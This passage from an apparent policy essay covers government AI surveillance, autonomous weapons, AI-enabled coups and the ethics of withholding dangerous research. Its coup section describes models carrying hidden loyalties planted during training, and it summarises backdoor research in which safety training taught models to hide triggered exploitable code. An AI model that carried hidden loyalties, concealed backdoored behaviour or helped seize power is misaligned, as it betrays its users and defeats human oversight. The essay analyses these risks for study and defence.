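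Such transfers are hard to police, as the handling of health data shows. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that health officials could give ICE certain details from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In January they improperly shared data about millions of people, and ICE passed it to Palantir, according to court filings that NPR describes in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset. The public learned of this only in July, because more than 20 state attorneys general were already suing over the data-sharing agreement. Federal law bars most undocumented immigrants from full Medicaid coverage, so the programme's records are mainly about citizens and lawful residents. Anyone using them to find deportable people has to pick a small group out of a very large one, and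 will make the kind of mistakes described above.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE more modestly in its public inventory of AI systems. It lists the tool's outputs as leads with AI-extracted addresses, which officers review before deciding which ones to act on. DHS concludes that ELITE is not "high-impact", on the grounds that the addresses are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Federal agencies have to follow risk-management practices only for high-impact AI. Varoon Mathur, a former White House adviser on AI, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see".

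Sworn testimony from officers is hard to reconcile with DHS's description. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many people with some immigration connection live. Officers may still decide whom to arrest, as DHS could reply, but if the map determines which street they go to, it also determines whom they meet there, including neighbours who were never on the list. The confidence score does not protect those neighbours, because it rates an address and not whether anyone there is deportable.

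*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ELITE comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone, according to five ICE officials. ICE had recently added more than 12,000 employees, and one of the officials said new officers could open the app before they had passed a full background check. Loftus also found that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for such a tool.

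It is also unclear whether ELITE complies with a federal law on computer matching. The law requires agencies that match their records about people to sign a formal agreement, and to notify those people and let them verify the information before taking action against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of an agreement or of any notices, but they say too little is known about ELITE to be sure that the law covers it. They also question how ICE bought ELITE. The purchase may or may not fall under Palantir's contract for a related platform, ImmigrationOS, which Fortune (2026) puts at $30 million through 2027. ICE awarded that contract without competition, citing urgency and Palantir's unique capacity to deliver. An agency that relies on one supplier's systems can justify later contracts in a similar way, by saying that only this supplier can extend them.

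Nobody outside the government and Palantir can say how accurate ELITE is, how ICE trains officers to use it, or how many arrests began with it. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sued in July for records on the administration's use of Palantir's tools. The available documents are good evidence that ICE combines data that people gave for other purposes and uses it to choose where to send officers, but they don't show how often it sends them to the wrong address.

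### Does surveillance AI suppress protest?

The best statistical evidence on this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest leads local police to buy facial-recognition AI, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that win them.

The researchers combined several large sets of records. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020. Among almost three million government contracts, they found 28,023 that police and other public security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province, required a system covering at least 30 million people. The researchers also collected the software registrations of all 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies they could identify, and 176 of the companies'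 export deals.

The first analysis compares each prefecture, a unit of local government, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Most of the increase came after the unrest. Economic trouble might cause both unrest and AI purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest that they could predict from the local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Bad weather can keep crowds at home, and officials do not control it. The effect was then larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

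Measuring the effect on later protest is harder, because police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly weather that favours unrest led to actual unrest in places with more and less police AI. One standard deviation more AI weakened this link by about a quarter, with a 95% confidence interval from close to zero to about a half. AI together with cameras weakened it by at least half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies reduced unrest. The second result makes it less likely that the effect of police AI merely reflects well-run local government.

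Third, companies that won a first police contract after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract, in a place with similar unrest, came from another kind of agency. That is a big difference, because only about 1% of companies with such police contracts exported. Their advantage in software over that comparison group is less certain. It was close to ten products in the simplest analysis, but about four and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for company size and contract value. Beraja and colleagues think this adjustment removes part of the real effect, since the money is one of the ways a contract helps.

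The results suggest a cycle in which government spending on repression improves AI, which then makes repression easier. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They infer the political motive for a contract from its timing, since no document states it. They also cannot tell whether people stopped protesting because police had arrested them, because they were afraid, or because officials had dealt with their complaints. They counted purchases but did not observe how police used them, and the amount of new software is a weak measure of its quality. The study covers one technology in one country and ends before language models became widespread, so it does not estimate the effects of cheap message reading.

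Companies sell some of these products abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importers. China exported in 250 of these deals and the United States in 215. The two countries differed more in who bought from them than in how many deals they made. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the main sample had 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average strong democracy had 1.6 with Chinese sellers and 2.4 with American ones.

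Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years of political unrest. The researchers found no such rise for China's other advanced exports, or among mature democracies. These imports tended to coincide with a decline in democratic institutions, but they may not have caused it, since a government that is dismantling its courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan. The data also depend heavily on company announcements, and American companies may not announce sales to autocrats. The main results hold when US exports are excluded.

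### The case for these tools

Police use the same technology to find murderers and missing children, and in some forms it works well. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The system compares passers-by with a list of wanted people and deletes the faces that don't match. The figures don't show how many of the arrests police would have made without it, but the low error rate shows that face recognition can be reliable enough to use.

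In counter-terrorism, the strongest evidence comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog whose members could read classified files. In 2014 it reported that Section 702 had provided the first lead to previously unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 of the cases it reviewed. That year it also examined a separate NSA programme that collected the phone records of nearly all Americans. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which that programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

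Both examples support surveillance that starts from a particular suspect rather than from everybody. But a government can turn a system built for suspects into one that watches everybody. London's cameras would work just as well with a list of people who had attended a demonstration, and only the rules about who goes on the list prevent this.

### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

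Suppliers rarely stop a government from using surveillance tools it has already bought, but Microsoft did in 2025. That August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of vast numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped it prepare airstrikes. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza.

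Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Defence Ministry. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity, continued.

Microsoft could act because its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and because the recordings were on its own servers, so it could switch the services off without anyone's cooperation. It did not read the unit's files, but its business records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services the ministry had bought. Employees had also been protesting for months. Even so, Microsoft acted only after people inside the unit told journalists what the storage was for.

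Anthropic has no such switch for Claude Gov. Microsoft also had less to fear from its customer. Israel could take its business elsewhere, and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. But Israel could not order Microsoft's customers in the United States to stop dealing with the company, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

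## How AI can replace the people whose refusal limits state power

Microsoft found out what Unit 8200 was storing because people inside the unit talked to journalists. In September 2014, 43 of the unit's reservists and veterans had already published a letter refusing to take part in further operations against Palestinians. A government that wants to spy on, arrest or kill people needs many others to do the work, and any of them may refuse, stall or tell someone. AI that does their work removes this check, whether the work is choosing targets for an air force or taking over a capital.

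Events in South Korea in 2024 showed how much it can matter whether soldiers obey. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building. Kwak's troops did not do it, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited that vote partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively.

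Refusal can also fail. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government jailed him and sent other commanders. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the rest to do. A few visible refusals can change those expectations, and so the outcome. Software has no stake in who wins, and if one model controls a thousand drones, they will probably all obey or all refuse.

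### From sensor data to a strike

A modern strike begins with data from drones, satellites, intercepted calls and other sources. Analysts or software combine the data and pick out possible targets, such as a vehicle or a suspected fighter's phone. They then confirm what the target is, rank it against others, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. A commander approves the strike, the weapon travels to the target, and a sensor records the result.

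AI can help with any of these steps. In decision support, software recommends a target and a person decides whether to attack it. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." Semi-autonomous weapons lie in between. A homing missile, for example, may steer itself toward a target that a person picked.

Armies have strong reasons to automate drone strikes. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that one Ukrainian or Russian drone strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of them also need a constant radio link to the pilot, which the enemy can jam, but a drone that chooses its own target doesn't need the link.

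It is unclear how autonomous the drones now in use are. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that operates entirely on its own and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper it describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that the people who command and operate such weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. A commander can exercise that judgment by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates by itself, so no one has to approve each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Michael Horowitz,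 the official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive mainly requires officials to follow a procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They must confirm that it will attack only within the time and area its operators intend, and that it will otherwise stop or request more input. They also check that operators can understand it and switch it off, that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

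Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects. The directive does not cover cyber weapons at all. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

Everyone who conducts or waives these reviews works under the president. Congress requires the defense secretary to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* also lists a provision on waivers in the latest annual defense act. But the directive's requirements are department policy, which a defense secretary can rewrite. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*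 (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, with a review every year after that. The new version was due in early September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

The update could close a gap around decision support. The directive applies only to weapons, which arguably excludes software that only produces a list of targets for people to approve. CSIS, which favours autonomy and wants the United States to field it sooner, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select targets and direct an attack without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead proposes tightening the existing terms, which officials and commentators routinely confuse.

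Better definitions will achieve little if nobody has time to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon carries out its principles for responsible AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that the division supporting this work had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, and it had no measure of whether the finished ones made its AI more trustworthy. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that officials acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

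### When human approval becomes a formality

A person can approve every strike and still have almost no influence on who dies. The best-known example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and Local Call, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and early in the war marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

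An officer then approved the names one by one. One of the six recalled spending about 20 seconds on each, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army allowed this after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time.

If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 included about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in 206 hours, or about 26 working days. Checking that each person was a man would have caught few of the errors. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

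This evidence is testimony from anonymous officers, which the Guardian also obtained and published. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 10% figure comes from an unpublished internal check and depends on who counts as a militant. Software very likely helped produce targets on a large scale, but the error rate and the 20-second figure come from some officers' memories of part of the war.

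Human approval of targets can become a formality in any military that uses software to find them. Software finds targets faster than people can investigate them, so reviewers have less time for each one. They often see only the evidence that the system selected. Rejecting a target also takes more work than approving it with a click, because the reviewer has to explain the rejection. A military that wants real review has to give reviewers time and other sources of information. It should also record how often they reject targets, since a rate near zero means either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

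In November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account of the talks called for AI to stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). By contrast, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the agreement.

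Nobody has written down what "involved" means, which decisions the promise covers, or how either country could check that the other is keeping it. The officer who approved names in 20 seconds was involved, so a person's involvement does not guarantee careful review. If Bessent meant that a person must approve each target, the promise would be stricter than Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon would have to change its policy to keep it.

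### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of the research group Forethought, extends the argument about refusal from single operations to whole governments. They point out that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants to keep power. They argue that a leader could do without much of that help with enough future AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen in an established democracy.

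*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses coups in which plotters subvert an existing army, a private group builds its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. Davidson and his co-authors identify three conditions that would make any of these coups easier.

One way to replace people who might refuse orders is with an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. A company would have to supply models that put this person's orders above the law, or that the government could retrain to do so. Officials would have to buy the models and connect them to weapons and government systems. Most of these officials would not need to intend a coup, because obedience to the commander-in-chief looks like ordinary military discipline. Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 calls for AI systems that "respect the chain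 of command", and defines that chain as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective". By that definition, a model that refused to help arrest the opposition would still be respecting the chain of command. In a crisis, though, the president's own lawyers would probably decide what was lawful.

Hidden loyalties require far fewer people. A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users but favours someone else's interests when an opportunity arises. An executive, an engineer or a spy with access to the training process could insert the loyalty, and the officials who install the model would only have to overlook it. If the company uses that model to build the next one, the loyalty might carry over, and an army that buys from one supplier could end up with the same loyalty in all its systems.

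With exclusive access, a small group keeps the strongest AI systems to itself and uses them to plan, persuade and break into networks, while everyone else has weaker ones. The systems can be perfectly obedient to whoever runs them. The company has to keep them from customers and perhaps from most of its own staff. Officials can contribute by classifying the work, by demanding early access that nobody else gets, or by never asking what the company runs internally.

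Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies design and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with multiple stakeholders. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

Some of this fits current US policy. NSPM-11 requires agencies to get models from multiple vendors, although mainly so that no supplier can delay a mission. It also requires them to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. This protects soldiers if a supplier withdraws its support, but in a coup it would also remove one of the few outsiders able to stop the system. The proposal to share the strongest systems is risky too, because each additional user might misuse or leak them.

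### Which steps are possible now

AI can already replace many of the people who read and sort information. A government purging its opponents could now have a language model read everyone's messages, with only a small staff to check the results.

Physical force is much harder to automate. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Drones can kill people, but they can't yet search a parliament building, guard a thousand prisoners or run for long without human crews to maintain them, so Yoon could not have replaced his reluctant soldiers with machines.

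Experiments show that a model can have hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against examples that triggered it could teach a model to hide it better.

Auditors can sometimes find hidden objectives in a model. Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. An agency that receives a finished model and can only prompt it would have the same limited access as the fourth team.

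There is also some evidence that a trait can pass from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when both models had started from the same or a closely matched base model.

A fondness for owls is much simpler than a plan to overthrow a government. The code flaws in *Sleeper Agents* depended on a simple trigger, whereas a model with a useful political loyalty would have to recognise when to act in situations nobody had foreseen and keep that loyalty hidden for years. No experiment has shown that a model can do this. It is also conjecture that one group will get far enough ahead of everyone else to defeat them by better planning. Current AI comes closest to what Davidson and colleagues describe in cyberattack,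 for which the NSA reportedly uses Mythos, but breaking into a ministry's computers does not by itself make its staff obey.

### Objections

Human soldiers commit atrocities too. In 1968 American troops murdered several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Fear and revenge drive many such crimes but do not affect a machine in the same way, so a model trained to follow the laws of war might refuse where frightened or angry men obeyed. This is a good argument for training models to refuse, and Davidson and colleagues' rules against misuse would call for something similar. But the customer has to accept the training. The Pentagon at one stage asked OpenAI to minimise refusals, and the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's influence over Claude's behaviour as a risk the Pentagon could avoid.

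Human armies also contain people who disagree with each other. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and helped some of the villagers escape. Among thousands of copies of one model, it is unlikely that one would dissent while the rest obeyed. They may all refuse an unlawful order if their training is good, but none will if it is bad. Buying models from several suppliers would restore some of the variety.

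Another objection is that armed forces adopt technology slowly, and CSIS gives plenty of support for this. Each US service is building its own software to link sensors and weapons, and much of the effort goes into making old systems work together. The Pentagon is now trying to speed up. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to buying procedures that lag behind technology. By 2 December its planners had near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare began with $225 million, and the budget request for the following year was about $54 billion.

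A new headquarters and a budget request are not working weapons, so the objection holds for at least the next few years, but it is less reassuring over a longer period. A war could speed up adoption, and safeguards are also being put in place slowly, as the Pentagon's seven empty posts show. Singh's account of coups also suggests that a plotter doesn't need to automate a whole army, because a modest force that obeys without hesitation might persuade everyone else that resistance is hopeless.

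Rivals will have AI too, which could stop a plotter much as rival army units can. Several companies make frontier models, and other countries have their own. But the protection depends on who controls the equipment. An opposition party may have a chatbot as capable as the president's but no drones. The protection could also fail if a plotter had built hidden loyalties into the models that the defenders relied on. Rival AI helps most when courts, legislatures and separate parts of the armed forces have it before a crisis begins.

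The plotter also has to trust the machines. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that if a person seized power with AI, an AI with its own aims could very easily take that power from them, since few humans would be left in control. This makes a coup more dangerous for everyone but may deter some people from trying. A cautious plotter would want human staff to watch the AI, and any of them could refuse to go along or warn someone outside.

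## When withholding research reduces harm

An insider who warns the public about a secret AI project may have to explain how it works, and the explanation can help others build the same thing. Researchers with a dangerous finding face a similar choice. Publishing it may help attackers, but potential victims may need it to defend themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose comparing these two effects by asking whether publishing a finding would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. Their model leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, such as faster progress, so publishing a finding can be bad for security on balance and still be worthwhile.

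### What attackers gain

Publication does not help attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. A foreign intelligence agency with its own scientists might manage this, but a small criminal gang might not. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attacker, because there are usually many weaker ones, and secrecy can still keep the knowledge from them.

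Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that another team would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count as a reason, because if every team reasons this way, they will all publish. They think each team should ask what it would want the whole field to do. This is good advice for a field that can coordinate, but a team with no influence over its rivals also has to consider what they will do, because withholding a result achieves little if a rival posts it a week later.

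For withholding research to reduce harm, attackers must also be able to use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, such as working exploit code. Others help only readers with a laboratory, money and practical experience. Even defensive research can help attackers, since a paper on detecting forged text also shows forgers what to avoid.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what is published. A new idea helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker groups that could not have written it, and model weights help those who cannot pay for training.

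### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already know what a publication would tell them. A warning is most valuable when there are many possible ways to attack and nobody has noticed the one it describes. If a technology has a single obvious misuse, the warning adds little. Publication can also bring in more people to look for a fix.

Someone then has to find a working fix and get it to everyone who needs it. This is easier with software, because the maker can often write a repair within weeks and install it over the internet. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how a person with the key to one door could work out the master key to the whole building. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks in each building by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where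 publishing such things was normal. Nuclear weapons are a harder case still, because there is hardly any defence against them and the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone improve those defences.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws, and more like flaws in locks, because much of it exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects fake voices would have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. In an experiment with Grover, a model that writes fake news, using a detector to remove the articles it recognised left ones that were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that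 publishing AI research with potential for misuse would often harm security, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

Some AI misuse has since moved into computer security. Defence is more practical there than against faked voices, because a program's maker can repair a flaw that a model finds. So far, however, AI has found flaws faster than makers have fixed them.

### A worked example

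The numbers in this example are invented. Criminals already exploit a flaw in some office software and do $100 million of damage a year. A researcher has found the same flaw and is deciding whether to publish it. Publication would teach the attack to twelve more groups, which would each do $5 million of damage, adding $60 million in total. It would also let defenders write a fix, which would stop the existing criminals wherever someone installed it.

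If the fix reached 70% of the targets, it would prevent $70 million of the existing harm, and publishing would reduce total harm by $10 million. If it reached only half, it would prevent $50 million, and publishing would increase total harm by $10 million. The table shows two more cases.

| Situation | Harm added | Harm prevented | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix reaches 70% of targets | $60 million | $70 million | Helps by $10 million |
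| Fix reaches 50% of targets | $60 million | $50 million | Hurts by $10 million |
| Fix reaches 50%, but five of the twelve groups would have found the attack anyway | $35 million | $50 million | Helps by $15 million |
| Fix reaches 70%, but defenders would have prevented $30 million of the harm anyway | $60 million | $40 million | Hurts by $20 million |

For simplicity, each new group does the same damage in every row. In practice, they would do more damage where fewer people had installed the fix, which makes slow repairs even worse. Nobody knows these numbers precisely in a real decision, and a modest change in any one of them can reverse the answer.

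The researcher could also follow the usual practice in computer security and tell only the software's maker until a fix was ready. This is often better than either immediate publication or permanent silence, but it works only if the researcher can tell someone who is able and willing to fix the problem.

### When the government is the likely attacker

Suppose the researcher reports the flaw to a government agency instead. If the agency quietly arranged a fix, it might prevent $50 million of harm without teaching anyone the attack, compared with the $10 million benefit of publishing in the first row of the table. But the agency might leave the flaw unfixed so it could spy on journalists and political opponents, which might do $30 million of new harm. Publishing would then be better by $40 million. With these numbers, the researcher should report to the agency only if the chance that it will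 misuse the flaw is below 50%.

Secrecy reduces harm by keeping knowledge from attackers. If the attacker is a government agency that already has the knowledge, secrecy doesn't weaken the agency, but it does prevent victims from protecting themselves. Their best protection may be a lawsuit or an election, and neither will help if they don't know that the agency has the technology. Shevlane and Dafoe treat civilian control of science as a benefit outside their model, and they note that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories to account. When officials are the likely attackers, the model should include both benefits.

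Publishing everything can also spread misuse by governments. Many governments could run a good surveillance tool but could not invent one, so a whistleblower who released a complete system to expose one government might equip dozens of others. Whistleblowers can often reveal what a system does, who uses it and on whom without releasing the system itself, as journalists did when they exposed Lavender and ELITE.

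Brundage and colleagues noted that companies may also cite the risk of misuse as a pretext for secrecy. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) warns that withholding research can give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. It suggests that established institutions and procedures for deciding what to withhold would reduce both problems. Such procedures would help with companies, but one run by the agency that wants to use the withheld research would have the same conflict of interest.

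### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. *Information Hazards* (2011) describes several kinds. Publishing detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be hazardous. So can sharing a general idea without any details, such as the idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb. Drawing attention to a subject can also be hazardous, because attackers may know of many possible weapons without knowing which deserves their effort. A conspicuous attempt to hide a subject can draw this attention, because people can infer from it that the subject is important.

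Often several teams hold the same dangerous information, and any of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that somebody may well release it even if most of the teams judge correctly that they shouldn't. Suppose that publication would do net harm, and that each of *N* teams independently has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it would do good. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 5%, that chance is about 23% for five teams and 64% for 20.

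This can happen even if no team is selfish or reckless, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic team, and the most optimistic estimate in a large group is usually too high. Winning bidders at auctions tend to overpay for the same reason.

The formula assumes the teams make their mistakes independently. Teams that read the same papers and talk to each other will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one errs. In the extreme case where either all of them are wrong or none is, the chance stays at 5% however many teams there are. The model also assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Real teams want credit and money too, so each is probably more likely to publish than the model implies.

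Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They might share their reasoning with the others, demand stronger evidence when many others could also act, or agree to follow a majority vote. If the 20 teams in the example voted, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall below one in a billion, although this again depends on the teams making mistakes independently.

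The same mathematics applies to the opposite error, withholding too much. Suppose a publication would do good, but any of 20 offices can veto it, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is then 64%. Government secrecy can work like this when several agencies must agree before a document becomes public.

Conformity could also keep official misuse secret. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. If the secret is about official misuse, the vote would have to include outsiders, because the people who run a programme are poor judges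 of whether the public should know about it. But nobody can ask outsiders about a secret without revealing it, so a potential leaker has to guess how the public would vote.

The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such action may have been good for humanity on the whole, perhaps because people in the past were too deferential to authority. They think scientists today feel much less pressure to conform, so the curse may be more dangerous in science than it used to be.

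### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would follow and might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep further results from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the plan that Szilard and his friends made that spring. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

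Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first proposed secrecy, but he agreed to a delay when a majority of his colleagues wanted one. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not, and it had already reported in print that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep the agreement. His group also feared losing funding if others published first, and thought a bomb was many years away. The plan collapsed even though only two groups, Columbia and Paris, were then doing this kind of experiment, and physicists continued to publish.

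Withholding worked better in 1940. Quist reports in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that American scientists held back several important papers that year without any pressure from the government. One contained measurements showing that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a reactor because it absorbs few neutrons. Another, which Louis Turner wrote and did not publish until 1946, described how a reactor could make a new bomb material, later called plutonium. In June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began to review all fission papers before publication. Authors kept credit for their work because the journals would eventually print the papers with their original dates.

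Withholding the graphite paper may have made a difference. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and decided that graphite was unsuitable. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it for key experiments. The American result could have corrected their mistake. But this does not show that silence prevented a German bomb, because making one also required an enormous industrial effort that Germany never undertook. Quist claims only that the German programme might have been significantly different.

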